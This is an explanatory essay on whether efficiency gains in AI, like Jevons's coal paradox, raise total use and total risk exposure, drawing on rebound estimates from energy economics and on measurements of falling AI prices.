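# Jevons effects in AI: whether efficiency gains increase total risk exposure

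## What a rebound effect is and what has to be measured

When a machine or service becomes cheaper to run, people use it more, and the extra use cancels part of the saving. Economists call the lost part the rebound effect. Sometimes the extra use is so large that total consumption of the resource rises. Economists call this backfire, or the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865. AI has become much cheaper to use since 2023, and people use far more of it. The same kind of question applies to harm, because the extra use could increase the total harm from AI even if each use becomes safer.

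Whether efficiency gains increase total harm is hard to determine because total harm is the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per use, and both are changing quickly, perhaps in opposite directions. Commonly quoted statistics measure neither quantity. They cover tokens sold, money spent and electricity consumed, and spending or electricity use can fall in a year when total harm rises.

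### Jevons on coal

In the early 1860s many people in Britain feared that the country would run out of coal. Steam engines had improved enormously over the previous half-century, and technological optimists expected the coal saved by another half-century of such improvement to relieve the shortage, as Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) recounts. Jevons argued in a chapter of *The Coal Question* (1865) that this was "wholly a confusion of ideas".

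Jevons reasoned that the coal an industry burns equals the number of plants multiplied by the average tons each burns. Suppose that blast furnaces, which smelt iron ore, need less coal for each ton of iron. Profits rise and attract new capital. The price of iron falls, demand for it grows, and eventually the coal burned by additional furnaces more than offsets the savings in each. Where this doesn't happen within one industry, Jevons added, cheap iron still stimulates other industries that burn coal. Economists now call the first effect a direct rebound and the second an indirect one, a distinction that *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) also uses.

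Jevons drew his evidence from the history of the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early design wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. Jevons remarked that it consumed no coal because its rate of consumption was too high. He then tabulated the work that engines got from one bushel (84 pounds) of coal. This rose from 5.59 million pounds of water raised by one foot to 80 million in less than a hundred years, while steam power spread to mines, waterworks and factories. In his most striking case, Scottish iron smelters cut the coal needed per ton of iron to less than a third, and their total coal consumption rose tenfold.

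The Scottish figures show that consumption rose after the efficiency gain, but not how much of the rise the gain caused. Britain was industrialising fast, so demand for iron would have grown even at the old price (a demand shift). Digitopoly separates two claims in the chapter. The weaker one is that coal savings will be smaller than the optimists forecast, which follows from almost any sensible view of how buyers behave. The stronger one is that there may be no saving at all, which depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Jevons wrote as if the stronger claim were a general rule. Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* points out that his larger forecast, that Britain would exhaust its coal and decline, failed because he did not foresee other sources of energy.

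### The revival of January 2025

The idea returned to economics in the 1970s, when the oil crisis made governments interested in fuel efficiency. Most economists who have since measured rebound in modern energy markets have found it well short of backfire. Computing researchers also used the idea before it became fashionable. Sharma (2024), in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*, used it to explain why electricity consumption at Google's data centres grew 3.7-fold from 2016 to 2022 while the company kept making them more efficient.

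The term became common in discussions of AI because of the prices the Chinese company DeepSeek set for its model R1. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January 2025 and described it as on par with o1, then a leading model from OpenAI, in mathematics, coding and reasoning. It charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, according to S&P Global, so R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much. A week later, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, fell by almost 17% in a day, a loss of nearly $600 billion in market value, as Kahn (2025) reported in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*. Investors reasoned, as the coal optimists had, that the world would buy less hardware if the same answer took less hardware to produce.

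Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied the same day in a post quoted in *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win* (Rogelberg, 2025). "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote, adding that as AI became more efficient "we will see its use skyrocket". In this analogy, chips take the place of coal, and runs of an algorithm take the place of turns of an engine. But Nadella was writing about use, while the shareholders were worried about chip sales. Chip sales can fall even as use skyrockets, if use grows by less than efficiency does, and neither side had a figure for how much use would grow.

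Environmental researchers applied the same analogy with coal to AI's use of electricity, water and minerals. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) argued in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* that making an AI model more efficient does not necessarily reduce AI's total consumption, and they thought an increase highly plausible. They also recorded the best historical counterexample: forecasts in the early 2000s of runaway electricity use by computers proved wrong, partly because forecasters underestimated efficiency gains. The history of computing therefore contains cases on both sides, and an analogy with coal cannot settle which AI will resemble.

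### Inference, tokens, agents and elasticity

Companies first train an AI model, which is a large one-off computation, and then run it to answer requests. Customers pay for the second step, called inference. Suppliers measure it in tokens, small pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a bill can include charges for the tokens a customer sends, the tokens the model writes, and any tokens it uses for intermediate reasoning, with a discounted rate for text the supplier has already processed and stored.

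A growing share of these tokens comes from agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. An agent usually has to reread its instructions and earlier work at each step. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access models from many companies, the average agent request in October 2026 carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request from a person, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). In November, agents accounted for 79% of the tokens there and 21% of the requests.

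The argument of January 2025 left out the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%, given here as a positive number. If a 1% price cut raises use by 0.3%, the elasticity is 0.3 and economists call demand inelastic. If it raises use by 1.3%, the elasticity is 1.3 and demand is elastic.

### When consumption of the resource rises

Suppose people make U uses of a system and each use needs r units of computing, so that total consumption is U × r. Engineers then raise efficiency by a factor k, and each use needs only r/k. If the supplier passes the whole saving on, the price of a use also falls to 1/k of what it was. With a constant elasticity e, use grows by a factor k^e. Total consumption becomes

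U × k^e × r/k = U × r × k^(e−1).

The last factor exceeds 1 only when e exceeds 1, which is the Jevons condition. The same condition applies to spending, because the price per use has fallen by the same factor as the computing per use. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining that also performs useful computation, proves the condition for spending.

Take k = 2, a doubling of efficiency. At an elasticity of 0.3, use rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or 23%, and consumption changes by a factor of 2^(−0.7), a fall of 38%. At an elasticity of 1 use exactly doubles, which cancels the gain. At 1.3 use rises by 146% and consumption by 23%. (The two 23 per cents are the same number, 2^0.3, but the first is growth in use and the second is growth in computing.)

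Energy economists usually express rebound as the percentage of engineers' expected saving that is lost to increased use. Doubling efficiency should save 50%. At an elasticity of 0.3 it saves 38%, so the rebound is 23%. At 1.3 the rebound is 146%, which is backfire. The formula is (k^e − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the factor by which efficiency improves and e is the elasticity. For small improvements the result is very close to e, which is why the classical definition equates rebound with the elasticity of demand for a service with respect to efficiency, as *Optimal Consumption and Investment with Energy-Efficiency Adoption* (2026) notes. In that paper's example of rebound without backfire, an appliance becomes 1.4 times as efficient, and its owner burns more fuel than before only if use rises by more than 40%.

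The economist Erik Brynjolfsson gave Planet Money two examples in which the resource is labour. Jets let each pilot carry passengers much farther in a day, but people flew so much more that airlines needed more pilots. Tractors also made each farmer much more productive, but people can eat only so much, so the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from about 40% around 1900 to under 2%.

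Three assumptions in the derivation matter in practice.

An elasticity above one is enough for backfire only if the price of a use falls as fast as the computing it needs. For most users the price falls more slowly, because they also pay for staff time, checking and integration. If computing is half the full cost of a task, doubling efficiency lowers the full cost by a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.3 to that full cost, use rises by 45% and total computing falls by 27%. If computing were the only cost, the same elasticity would raise total computing by 23%. Jevons's furnaces were a similar case, since coal was only one of the costs of making iron.

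The elasticity also has to stay constant over the whole price fall. Elasticity is defined for very small price changes, but AI prices have fallen by factors of ten and more. Demand may be elastic while falling prices open up new applications, then become inelastic once people have most of what they want, as with food.

The third assumption is that nothing else changes. Rebound should be measured by comparing use after the efficiency gain with use in a world without it, which is the definition *Optimal Consumption and Investment with Energy-Efficiency Adoption* proposes. A simple before-and-after comparison attributes every change in demand to efficiency. For Jevons's Scottish iron, it would imply an elasticity of about 3, which is so high that it is better evidence of an industrial boom than of how buyers respond to price. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, because models have improved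 while getting cheaper.

Efficiency gains increase total computing only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1, and many estimates are close to that threshold. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) surveys estimates for rented cloud computing that range from about 0.5 to 1.2, and Demirer and colleagues put short-run elasticities for AI models just above 1. The effect on total computing is therefore uncertain, although use rises at any elasticity above zero. Some writers still assume that demand for AI is elastic. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, for example, expects an elasticity above 1 for inference because lower prices make new applications viable.

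### From uses to harm

Harm per use is the expected harm from one use, which is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. Total exposure is the number of uses in a stated period multiplied by harm per use. It excludes the benefits of extra uses, which policymakers have to weigh against the harm.

The product has the same form as Jevons's, which multiplies the number of works by the tons of coal each uses. In Jevons's case, the second factor falls automatically when efficiency rises, because a more efficient furnace by definition burns less coal per ton of iron. A lower token price does not by itself change the chance that an agent deletes the wrong files. *The Headless Firm* (2026) makes a similar point about business costs. It divides the cost of giving a task to an agent into the cost of computing and the expected cost of errors, which is the probability of an error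 times the amount at stake. The computing cost can approach zero. Better models may lower the probability of an error, but the amount at stake depends on the value of the transaction, and there is no reason to expect that value to fall with the price of tokens.

If h is harm per use before the efficiency gain and h′ is harm per use after it, total exposure changes by a factor of k^e × h′/h. If efficiency doubles (k = 2), the elasticity e is 0.3 and harm per use doesn't change, exposure rises by 23%. It rises even though computing consumption falls by 38%, which means the Jevons condition isn't met. Exposure stays level only if harm per use falls by about 19%.

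A hypothetical company gives agents a million tasks a month, and one in 100,000 goes wrong at a cost of $50,000. Harm per use is 50 cents, and total exposure is $500,000 a month. The price of a task then halves, and the company responds weakly, with an elasticity of 0.3, so it runs about 23% more tasks. Its computing bill falls by 38%, but if harm per use stays the same, its expected losses rise to about $616,000 a month. A manager who watched only the bill would wrongly think that the company was using agents less.

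Assuming that harm per use stays fixed is a simplification that can overstate or understate total harm. When the price falls, people start using AI for tasks that were not worth paying for before. Many of these tasks will be trivial, such as summarising documents that nobody would otherwise have read, and will lower the average harm. Others may raise it, such as agents that run for longer with less supervision, or misuse attempts by people who could not afford the old price. A single elasticity for all AI use hides these differences, so an estimate should treat kinds of use separately wherever their harms differ much.

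Anyone estimating a rebound effect also has to choose what counts as one use. On OpenRouter, tokens grew 25-fold in the year to November 2026, both because customers sent more requests and because each request became longer. Counting tokens as uses would treat an agent's rereading of its own notes as thousands of new chances for harm. Counting requests can also overstate the chances for harm, because an agent may make a hundred requests to carry out one fraud. The best unit is the one in which the harm happens, which is a completed task for accidents and a misuse attempt for crime.

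### Four totals that people confuse

Much of the public argument about Jevons and AI arises because people use "Jevons effect" to describe changes in different totals. The table shows how each total responds to an efficiency gain. Its figures assume that efficiency doubles, suppliers pass the full saving on to customers, and harm per use stays the same.

| Total | How it is built | It rises when | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 1.3 |
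|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | uses × tokens per use | elasticity is above 0, if tokens per use stay the same | +23% | +146% |
| Spending | uses × price per use | elasticity is above 1 | −38% | +23% |
| Computing and energy | uses × computing or energy per use | elasticity is above 1, if the price falls only because each use needs less | −38% | +23% |
| Harmful events | uses × probability of a harmful event per use | use grows faster than the probability falls | +23% | +146% |

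Between early January and late November 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold, while the average price per token fell by 84%. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, who saw the "Jevons paradox in action" because companies were spending more on AI even though tokens had become cheaper. By the end of November, spending growth had slowed sharply. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, granted that Jevons had been right about tokens but objected that Wall Street cares about dollars. Both used the term correctly, but Slok applied it to total spending and Phillips to total tokens.

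Others get the threshold itself wrong. Demirer and colleagues at one point describe the paradox as falling prices causing the total quantity demanded to increase, which happens with nearly every product. Kedrosky's *Chart of the Day* (2026) concluded from flat spending on OpenRouter that elasticity was falling ever closer to zero, but flat spending under falling prices means an elasticity of about 1. With the thirteenfold yearly price fall that Kedrosky cites, an elasticity of zero would have cut spending by 92%. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity was 1.2 for the fourth quarter. It also reports that paid tokens grew by 39% in the latest four weeks compared with the previous four, while spending did not grow. An investor could fairly call that the end of the Jevons effect, but someone estimating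 harm would still count it as rapid growth, at least to the extent that more tokens meant more tasks.

Computing and energy need more care than the other rows, because prices also fall for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Phillips attributes part of the 2026 decline to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. When a supplier halves its price by cutting its margin, each use needs as much computing as before. At an elasticity of 0.3, spending then falls by 38% and computing rises by 23%. Tokens don't measure computing directly either, as EconoTimes notes, since a large model needs more hardware per token than a small one. Energy use can also grow more slowly than computing when chips and data centres improve. Between 2015 and 2022, the workload of the world's data centres grew by 340% and their energy use by 20–70%, according to figures in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data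 and artificial intelligence* (2026). Energy per unit of work therefore fell by between 61% and 73%, and anyone tracking only electricity would have missed most of the growth in use.

The number of harmful events is the total closest to risk exposure, but a leaked password and a disabled hospital each count as one event. Exposure weights each event by its severity, so it can rise while the number of events falls if the remaining events are worse.

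An estimate of total exposure takes these steps:

1. Measure how far the price has fallen at fixed capability, meaning the cheapest price at which a given level of performance can be bought.
2. Estimate how much use grew because of that fall, and set aside the growth that would have come at an unchanged price.
3. Convert use into the units in which harm occurs, such as agent tasks or misuse attempts.
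4. Measure harm per use for each kind of use, and how fast it is changing.
5. Multiply the two, and compare the result with exposure in a world without the price fall.
6. Choose measures according to which factor they reduce, the number of uses or the harm per use.

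## What energy economics found when it measured rebound

Economists have studied rebound in energy use for more than forty years, and most predictions about cheaper AI borrow from their findings. Studies of a single service, such as driving or household electricity, usually find that increased use cancels 5% to 40% of the expected saving. Studies of whole economies often find that more than half of the saving disappears, and a few find no lasting saving. A forecaster who applies one of these figures to AI needs to know which kind of study it came from.

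### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

Direct and indirect rebound occur in households as well as in Jevons's iron industry. Someone who buys a more fuel-efficient car may drive further (direct rebound) and spend the money saved on a flight, which also burns fuel (indirect rebound). When millions of drivers need less petrol, the price of oil falls and other people buy more of it. Cheaper transport may also help the economy grow. Economy-wide rebound is the sum of these responses.

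Economists can seldom observe people switching to a machine that is more efficient but otherwise identical, so they usually estimate direct rebound from how use responds to the price of fuel or electricity. This method assumes that halving the fuel needed per mile has the same effect as halving the fuel price. Under that assumption, a price elasticity of 0.1 means a direct rebound of about 10%. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) cites conflicting evidence on the assumption. In one study drivers responded less to efficiency than to fuel prices, in another they responded more, and a third found no difference.

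Gillingham and colleagues selected recent studies of rich countries that credibly isolated the effect of price, such as by running an experiment or using data that follow the same places over time. The table shows their selection, with elasticities written as positive numbers.

| Service and place | Years | Price elasticity of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol, US | 1975–1980 | 0.21–0.34 |
| Petrol, US | 2001–2006 | 0.03–0.08 |
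| Driving, US | 1997–2001 | 0.045 |
| Driving, Canada | 1990–2004 | 0.08 |
| Driving in new cars, California | 2001–2009 | 0.23 |
| Driving, Germany | 1997–2009 | 0.46 |
| Household electricity, Illinois | 2003–2004 | 0.10 |
| Household electricity, California | 1999–2007 | 0.09 |
| Household electricity, Connecticut | 2011 | 0.12 |

Most of these studies imply a direct rebound of 5–25%. They cover only short and medium periods, because long-run responses are harder to estimate credibly. Older surveys, such as Greening, Greene and Difiglio (2000), found wide ranges in most sectors.

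The figure for American driving comes from Small and Van Dender (2007), who estimated higher rebound for earlier years and found that it declines as incomes rise. This is probably because a richer driver's time is worth more, so fuel is a smaller share of a trip's total cost once time is included. The elasticity of American petrol demand also fell between the late 1970s and the early 2000s. By the same logic, poorer countries should show larger responses, but the estimates that Gillingham and colleagues collected for them mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.4. Those estimates are based on poor data, so they are weak evidence either way.

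Energy economists call a 20% rebound modest, which is accurate for fuel consumption. If cars become twice as efficient and the elasticity of driving with respect to efficiency is 0.2, people drive 15% more and burn 43% less fuel. But if the crash risk per mile stays the same, crashes also rise by 15%. The energy literature contains almost no cases of direct rebound large enough to increase total energy consumption, known as backfire, but in almost every case people used more when use became cheaper.

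### When the new machine is also better

Gillingham and colleagues distinguish between a costless efficiency gain that leaves the rest of a product unchanged and a policy that leads people to use a different product. Two field studies by Lucas Davis show how much this distinction can matter.

In the first, households that received more efficient washing machines washed only slightly more clothes, implying a price elasticity of 0.06. Cheaper washing explains only part of that increase, because the new machines were also larger and gentler on clothes, and people put more into each load.

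The second study, by Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, examined a Mexican programme that paid people to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners. Electricity use fell by only 7% after a household replaced its refrigerator and rose after it replaced its air conditioner. The rise would be a clear case of backfire if greater efficiency caused it, but Gillingham and colleagues suspect that much of the effect in both cases had other causes. The new refrigerators may have been much larger and the new air conditioners quieter, and the households had also received money.

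AI is closer to the Mexican air conditioners than to the textbook case, because a new model is usually both cheaper and better than its predecessor. An estimate of total harm should include all the extra use, whether lower prices or better models caused it, but predicting the effect of a price cut alone requires separating the two.

### From one service to a whole economy

Researchers usually estimate indirect rebound by working out what households buy with the money they save, and how much energy it takes to produce those purchases. Most of the recent estimates that Gillingham and colleagues reviewed are between 5% and 15%. *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (Stern, 2020) describes a British study by Chitnis and Sorrell that found a combined direct and indirect rebound of 41% for domestic gas, 48% for electricity and 78% for vehicle fuel.

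For a small efficiency gain, the share of the saving lost through lower energy prices is d/(d + s), where d is the price elasticity of demand for energy and s is that of supply. If d is 0.4 and s is 1, the loss is 29%. If d is 0.6 and s is only 0.2, it is 75%. Gillingham and colleagues calculate similar figures and expect 20–30% for oil, since producers can expand supply in the long run. This effect cannot cause backfire by itself, because the share lost never exceeds 100%. But it can be large for AI chips. When chips are so scarce that supply can't respond, s is close to zero and other customers take up nearly all the capacity that an efficiency gain frees.

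Rebound from economic growth is harder to estimate. Cheaper energy services may make energy-intensive industries expand, lead to further inventions, or free up money that, when spent, puts idle workers and machines to use. Gillingham and colleagues doubt that these effects are large. In what they call a subjective assessment, they put the upper limit on total rebound at 60% for most cases, made up of 30% from household responses, 25% from energy prices and 5% from growth.

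Most economy-wide estimates come from computable general equilibrium models, which simulate producers, consumers and trade as a set of equations. Researchers solve the model with and without an efficiency improvement and compare energy use. In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 21 such studies and found a mean rebound of 58%, compared with 71% in 12 studies that used other methods. They concluded that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings, although they called the averages crude.

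The highest credible estimates come from statistical work on historical data. *Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions* (Bruns, Moneta and Stern, 2019) looked for sudden falls in American energy use that changes in energy prices and GDP did not explain, treated them as efficiency improvements, and tracked energy use afterwards. After four years the rebound was about 100%, meaning roughly all of the initial saving was lost.

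In *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?*, Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2021) extended the method to France, Germany, Italy and the UK as well as the US. They added information from 41 to 56 other economic series per country to reduce the risk that an omitted influence was driving the result. They estimated that rebound after two years ranged from 78% to 101%.

These results depend on the assumption that an unexplained fall in energy use is an efficiency gain. If the fall was a temporary dip that faded for an unrelated reason, the method would count the fading as rebound. Stern, who worked on both studies, grants that it is easy to question whether the American study identified an efficiency improvement at all. The method also leaves out efficiency gains that come with better use of labour or capital, and many real inventions bring both.

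### Why the economy-wide figures are larger and less certain

Economy-wide estimates are larger partly because they count more responses, though some of those responses reduce rebound. In a model by the economist Derek Lemoine, an efficiency gain across all sectors gives a rebound of 40% at fixed prices and 38% once prices and wages adjust. The rebound falls because the energy industry shrinks, and producing energy itself takes energy. Some models produce negative rebound, where the economy saves more energy than engineers predicted.

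Researchers can give efficient washing machines to some households and compare them with others, but they can't compare the American economy with one in which efficiency stood still. Economy-wide estimates depend on modellers' assumptions instead, which makes them more uncertain. One study that Brockway and colleagues reviewed put rebound in electricity use at above 100% for Scotland, and another put it at about 30% for the UK as a whole. The difference arose largely because Scotland exports much of its electricity. The UK estimate rose from 21% to 47% when the modellers let the supply of labour respond to wages. Across all the models, varying the assumptions gave results from about 12% to more than 200%.

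Statistical studies are just as fragile. One produced rebound estimates ranging from −2,716% for Brazil to 636% for Indonesia. Another, covering 55 countries, found a rebound of 90% in the short run and −36% in the long run. Stern attributes that reversal to the equation's form, which makes the long-run response 13 times the short-run one by construction.

Efficiency is also hard to measure across a whole economy. Several studies use energy per dollar of GDP as a proxy. But when people respond to efficient cars by driving more, energy per dollar falls less than it otherwise would, so the proxy already includes much of the rebound that the studies are trying to measure. Stern concludes that such studies probably miss most of the rebound. Measuring AI's efficiency by total computing per dollar of AI revenue would repeat this mistake.

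The averages in Brockway and colleagues' review are therefore best read as evidence that a small direct rebound does not rule out a large total one. They depend too much on modelling choices to be used as an estimate of rebound in AI.

### The Khazzoom-Brookes dispute

The economists Daniel Khazzoom, in 1980, and Leonard Brookes, from 1984, revived Jevons's stronger claim that efficiency gains raise total energy use. *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory* (Magee and Devezas, 2016) describes both as holding that backfire is inevitable. In 1992, Harry Saunders named the claim the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and put it into a standard model of economic growth.

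In Saunders's model, firms make output from energy and from a combination of capital and labour. With energy prices fixed and capital unable to adjust, rebound is

R = σ/(1 − S),

where S is the share of energy in total costs and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace other inputs with energy when energy becomes relatively cheaper. If output stayed the same, rebound would simply equal σ. The division by 1 − S adds the energy needed for the extra output that cheaper production makes possible.

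If σ is 0.7 and S is 0.1, rebound is 78%. Stern calculates that it reaches about 83% in the long run, when firms can also build more capital. Backfire in the short run requires σ above 0.9. Lemoine's numerical work uses substitution elasticities that average 0.33, which would give 37% in Saunders's formula, but some research that Stern cites puts σ between 0.6 and 1. Much of the theoretical dispute is a disagreement about the value of σ.

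Gillingham and colleagues object that the structure of such models largely determines their results. Saunders's model has a single sector, which in effect makes energy-intensive goods perfect substitutes for everything else. If firms had to combine inputs in fixed proportions, rebound would be zero. Gillingham and colleagues think energy mostly complements other inputs, since nobody consumes it for its own sake. They see no convincing evidence of economy-wide backfire.

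Outside the journals the argument was cruder. Amory Lovins, a prominent advocate of energy efficiency, wrote that rebound in the US was very small if it existed at all, and pointed out that people don't drive twice as much when their cars are twice as efficient. The Breakthrough Institute's *Energy Emergence*, which argues that rebound is large, responded by citing Lovins's 1984 forecast that the era of building large power stations was over. American electricity consumption rose from 2,400 billion kilowatt-hours in 1984 to 4,000 billion in 2000. Lovins's forecast was wrong, but the economy also grew in that period, and the figures don't show how much of the increase efficiency caused.

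Lighting is the strongest historical case for large rebound. Long records are rare, and Fouquet and Pearson's UK data are among the best known. Tsao and colleagues found that spending on light stayed at a constant share of GDP over three centuries, even though lamps became enormously more efficient. Stern explains that this implies a rebound of 100% only if demand for light grows exactly in line with income and efficiency accounts for the whole fall in the price of light. If demand grows faster than income, part of the increase is due to wealth, and the rebound is below 100%.

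Magee and Devezas looked for materials and devices, including information technology, in which technical progress had reduced total material use. In their model, total use of a material falls only if the elasticity of demand is below (k − n)/(k + g), where k is the yearly rate of technical progress, n is population growth and g is growth in income per person. If n is 1% and g is 2%, the elasticity must be below 0.4 for a technology that improves by 3% a year, but only below 0.93 for one that improves by 40%, because population and income growth matter little when progress is that fast. None of their 57 cases met the condition. However, they assumed that demand responds equally to price and income, so the result is better evidence that total use kept rising than that efficiency was the reason.

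Steve Sorrell reviewed the dispute in 2009 and judged that the arguments for backfire were mostly rhetorical, anecdotal or dependent on restrictive models. But he thought economy-wide rebound was larger than usually assumed. A decade later, Stern had better studies to draw on and still found no definitive answer. Backfire appears to be rare for single energy services in rich countries, but whether it occurs across whole economies is an open question.

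### Conditions that favour backfire, and whether AI meets them

Demand for the service has to be far from saturated. People don't add heating once a house is warm, and a driver has only so many hours in the day. Some uses of AI are limited too, because a person can read only so many answers. Agents weaken this limit, since they can use each other's output without anyone reading it, and the growth of tokens on OpenRouter shows no sign that demand from agents is saturating. AI meets this condition better than most energy services do, though this varies by use.

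*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how full adoption of AI would change American energy use outside data centres. Commercial buildings would save 0.22 quadrillion British thermal units a year, while industry would use 1.25 quadrillion more and transport 1.12 quadrillion more. The net increase is several times the electricity that American data centres used in 2023. The results depend heavily on how saturated demand is in each sector. He and colleagues assumed that demand would respond much more strongly in freight and manufacturing than in offices, and the contrast between sectors follows largely from that assumption. Nobody has estimated AI-specific rebound for these sectors, so they took their ranges from studies of other technologies.

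Backfire is also more likely when the input that becomes cheaper is one that many industries use. In Lemoine's model, rebound is 28% for efficiency gains outside the energy industry and 80% for gains within it, because gains within it lower the price of energy for everyone. Luccioni and colleagues make the same point about steam engines, electricity and the internet, and cite the view that large AI models belong in this group. AI inference meets this condition, since a fall in its price reaches programmers, law firms and fraudsters.

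AI uses differ most in computing's share of their total cost. Under Saunders's formula, backfire requires σ above 0.99 if energy is 1% of a firm's costs, but only above 0.7 if energy is 30%. A hospital that uses AI to draft letters spends very little on computing compared with what it pays the doctors who check them, so halving the token price will hardly change how many letters it sends. For a service that runs agents with little human supervision, computing may be one of the largest costs. Backfire is therefore most likely in the uses that involve the least human labour, which may also be the ones with the fewest checks on harm.

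The last condition is how long people have had to adjust. Drivers can change their trips within days, but they need years to replace a car or move house, and inventing a new industry takes longer. Generative AI has been widely used for only a few years, and Demirer and colleagues' elasticities for AI models, which are just above 1, are short-run estimates. Long-run responses are usually larger, but in this case they could be smaller if suppliers cut investment when demand falls short of expectations, or if the most valuable uses came first.

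On these criteria, efficiency gains are more likely to cause backfire in AI computing than they were in cars or refrigerators. Backfire is most likely for automated uses and least likely where AI assists expensive professionals, and a single rebound figure taken from energy studies would be wrong for both.

### Whether efficiency alone can shrink AI's footprint

Patterson and colleagues predicted that the carbon footprint of training AI models would level off and then shrink as chips, models and data centres improved. Partly in reply, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford observe that data centres have become more efficient, yet Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than the year before. They also point out that DeepSeek's R1 took relatively little computing to train but writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so extra computing in use can offset the saving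 in training.

The paper's argument extends beyond computing. An AI system that routes delivery vans more efficiently may lead people to order more often, and AI that targets advertisements increases sales and therefore manufacturing. The paper does not claim that every such effect is harmful. It cites Google's finding that navigation with AI reduces emissions by 3.4% on average, alongside research suggesting that automation at home and at work increases resource use. Its main conclusion is that companies' incentives, regulation and social habits determine the total effect as much as engineering does.

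The best objection is that the dot-com era's forecasts of runaway electricity demand failed. Luccioni and colleagues themselves cite this history from Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, who study the energy use of computing. The forecasts missed large efficiency gains in data centres and also suffered from poor data, flawed methods and inaccurate reporting. Luccioni and colleagues accept this, join the call for better data from companies, and grant that a focus on efficiency was largely enough to contain the environmental impact of computing in the past. They reply that AI need not follow the same path, and that electricity in data centres is only part of its footprint. They also acknowledge Sorrell's criticism that Jevons's paradox oversimplifies how efficiency, growth and behaviour affect one another.

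Later evidence is consistent with their warning. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and more renewable energy. Like the chip shipments, this comparison cannot separate growth caused by efficiency from other growth.

That distinction matters less to their conclusion than it may seem. Suppose efficiency doubles and rebound is zero, but better models triple the demand for AI at an unchanged price. Computing still rises by 50%, and the footprint grows, even though efficiency halved what the world would otherwise have used. The forecasts of the early 2000s failed because efficiency kept pace with demand for some years. Whether it does so again depends on how fast efficiency and demand each grow, and rebound is only one source of demand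 growth.

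## Measuring how far prices fell and how use responded

Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from 7% a year to more than 90%, while the cost of running the best available model has been rising. These figures mostly describe different prices, so anyone estimating a rebound effect has to choose a price before measuring how use responded to it. The response is harder to measure because people would have used more AI in 2026 even at the old prices, so crediting all the growth to cheaper tokens overstates the elasticity.

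### Price per token

Suppliers post a price per million tokens for every model they sell. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 of these prices, mostly from archived web pages, and tracked each model's price from January 2025 to July 2026. On this measure, prices fell only 7% a year.

The figure is low because suppliers of the leading models rarely change a price after launch. On OpenRouter, Demirer and colleagues found that closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, weighting each model by its tokens. The rate was 10.5% for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that any company can run them and sell access. Suppliers usually release a better model at about the old price, as Anthropic did when Claude 4 Sonnet followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Customers who switched got more for their money at the same price per token.

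The average price OpenRouter's customers paid was also fairly steady during 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Over the same year, the model behind the median token they bought became much more capable, with its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis rising from 0.30 to 0.44. Customers got better models for about the same price instead of paying less.

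Some list prices have gone up. In *There's not enough AI*, the investor Tunguz (2026) notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's leading Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations.

### Price at fixed capability

Buyers who need a certain standard of work care about the price of a fixed level of capability, which has fallen much faster than the price of any given model.

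Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast prices fell using benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. They calculated the cost of running each test by multiplying the number of tokens a model used by the lowest price any supplier charged for them. They then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both cost and score. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, the central estimate was a factor of 4.7 a year. But that estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the software data are consistent with no fall.

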